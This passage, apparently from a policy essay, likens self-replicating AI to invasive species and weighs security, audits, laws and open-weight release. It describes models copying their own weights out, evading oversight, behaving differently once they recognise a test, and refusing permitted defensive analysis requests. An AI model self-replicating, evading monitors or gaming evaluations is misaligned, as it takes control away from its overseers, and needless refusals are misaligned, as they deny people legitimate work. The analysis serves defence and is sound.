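| The model copies itself out | Limits on what the model can reach, and monitoring | Whoever runs the model | EU code, California law, company safety policies |
| Other software carries a copy | Model-hosting sites and device security | Hosting sites, device makers and owners | Laws against hacking and malware |

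Publishing a model's weights corresponds to deliberate release in the biological scheme, and a model copying itself out corresponds to escape. A copy inside other software resembles a stowaway. Zhou and Freeman describe how malware could carry the weights or download them again from a public site. Theft has no category among the six biological pathways because they classify how species travel, regardless of whether anyone had permission to move them.

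Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including losing control of a model. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. The act relies mostly on disclosure and does not set a security standard.

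Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their commitments on replication while models have been getting better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so results no longer hold up a release. Both companies may still catch a dangerous model through other tests, such as those for hacking ability.

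In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore do little about GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is still sensible, because an export rule cannot recall a published file. Australia made a similar choice when it kept plants already growing in the country on its list of permitted seeds.

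### Matching measures to routes

Like heat treatment for pallets, security at the developer acts before anything leaves, and it works against theft, accidents and self-copying at once. One option is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, so with a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, removing a copy would take at least 100 days, which would give staff time to notice. The same limit would not protect a model with 9 billion parameters, which could be copied out in a few hours.

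Reviewing a model before its weights are published is the counterpart of import screening, but it is more like testing a biological control agent, because nobody can undo the release. Reviewers would need to test what the model could do after others had altered it. One open-weight model refused to take part in more than half of the runs by Air and colleagues, but anyone who has the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

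Nearly all published models pose no self-replication risk, so a regulator that reviewed every one would face the same base-rate problem as weed screening. Reviewing only models above a capability threshold would avoid most cases of wrongly refusing harmless models.

Cloud providers are best placed to carry out inspections. They can verify who is renting computers and investigate unusual account activity, which could stop a copy trying to rent its own hardware. These checks would miss copies on hijacked household devices, just as port inspectors miss fungal spores that arrive on the wind.

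*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents register their copies and that a responsible person or company can be liable for what unregistered copies do. Registered agents would also report any unregistered agents they meet. These rules could help a company keep track of its own agents. A thief would not register a stolen model, but the reporting rule might expose it.

Outside evaluators could play the role of the officials who audit overseas treatment companies for Australia. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, with access to unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our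 first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People working inside an AI company can check whether staff follow a security rule, which they couldn't learn from reviewing documents. But they work there by agreement with the company they are inspecting, whereas Australia can refuse goods treated by a company that fails an audit.

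### What border and ballast checks suggest

New Zealand measures how much its border checks miss by searching a random sample of passengers who have just passed them. A cloud provider could do the same by fully investigating 1,000 random accounts that had passed its identity checks. If it found no false identities, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. A provider with a million customers could still have up to about 3,000 false accounts. Random audits can therefore show whether the checks generally work, but they cannot rule out that a self-replicating AI has obtained an account.

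Developers could audit their defences with unannounced exercises in which an authorised team tries to move harmless dummy files out. If monitors caught 18 of 20 attempts, the estimated leakage rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. That estimate would still be more informative than a count of blocked attempts, which could rise because attacks had increased or because detection had improved.

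Such exercises need to continue after a safeguard goes into use, because many ballast treatment systems passed their approval tests and then failed on working ships. AI safeguards are also harder to test because a model may behave differently during a test. AISI saw models identify their environment as a simulation and then refuse the task, which could make them look less capable than they were. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated none of them highly on whether its results would apply in the real world.

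Better security at closed developers does not stop published models from spreading, just as cleaner ballast water does not stop mussels from travelling on hulls. A government that dealt only with theft would leave open the easiest route, which is copying open-weight models. The agents in both 2026 experiments copied the weights of such models.

### The case for open weights

Publishing weights has large benefits. Outside researchers can examine and modify a model, small companies can build on it, and users can keep running it whatever its developer decides. Much of the research on replication also depends on open-weight models.

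Open-weight models can help defenders too. After an attack involving OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse what had happened. Leading American models had refused its requests, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026). A ban on open weights would have left Hugging Face with fewer tools, while attackers could have kept using the copies they already had.

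The case for release is strongest for models no more capable than those already public, because releasing another adds little risk. It is weakest for the first small model that could sustain itself on ordinary devices, because a few weeks of testing before publication would delay its benefits only slightly, while a mistaken release would be permanent.

Advisor Perspectives suggests making the best models widely available for defensive work, with tighter controls on features such as unsupervised internet connections. That is a good compromise for models on a developer's own servers, but the developer cannot enforce those controls once people run the weights themselves.

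### Where the comparison breaks down

For software, the closest equivalent to a port of entry is the computer it runs on. Data centres are therefore a useful checkpoint for the largest models, but small models can run in too many places for anyone to inspect them all.

According to the establishment formula, cutting arrivals lowers the risk of a biological invasion. For self-replicating AI, the chance of a first leak matters much more than the number of leaks, because a single leaked file can supply any number of copies. If that chance is 10% a year, a leak within ten years is about 65% likely. Reducing it to 1% a year lowers the ten-year figure to about 10%.

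Identical copies also violate the formula's assumption of independence, because a security update that stops one may stop them all. This could make them easier to eradicate than insects, but many cheap devices never receive updates.

Published model weights are harder to remove than an established pest, which officials can sometimes eradicate from an island. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a file, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

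In one respect, AI is easier to control than trade. Thousands of companies make wooden pallets, but only a few train the strongest AI models, so a government could inspect them all closely. But their lead is short. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a small open-weight model did as well as a closed OpenAI model released only two months before the study. Strict security at a few companies may therefore provide only months of protection against a given capability.

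Device makers and owners could use that time to secure the machines that copies would spread to. Anthropic recommends strengthening such systems, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Securing them would also stop much ordinary malware, so it would be worth doing even if self-sustaining AI never appeared.
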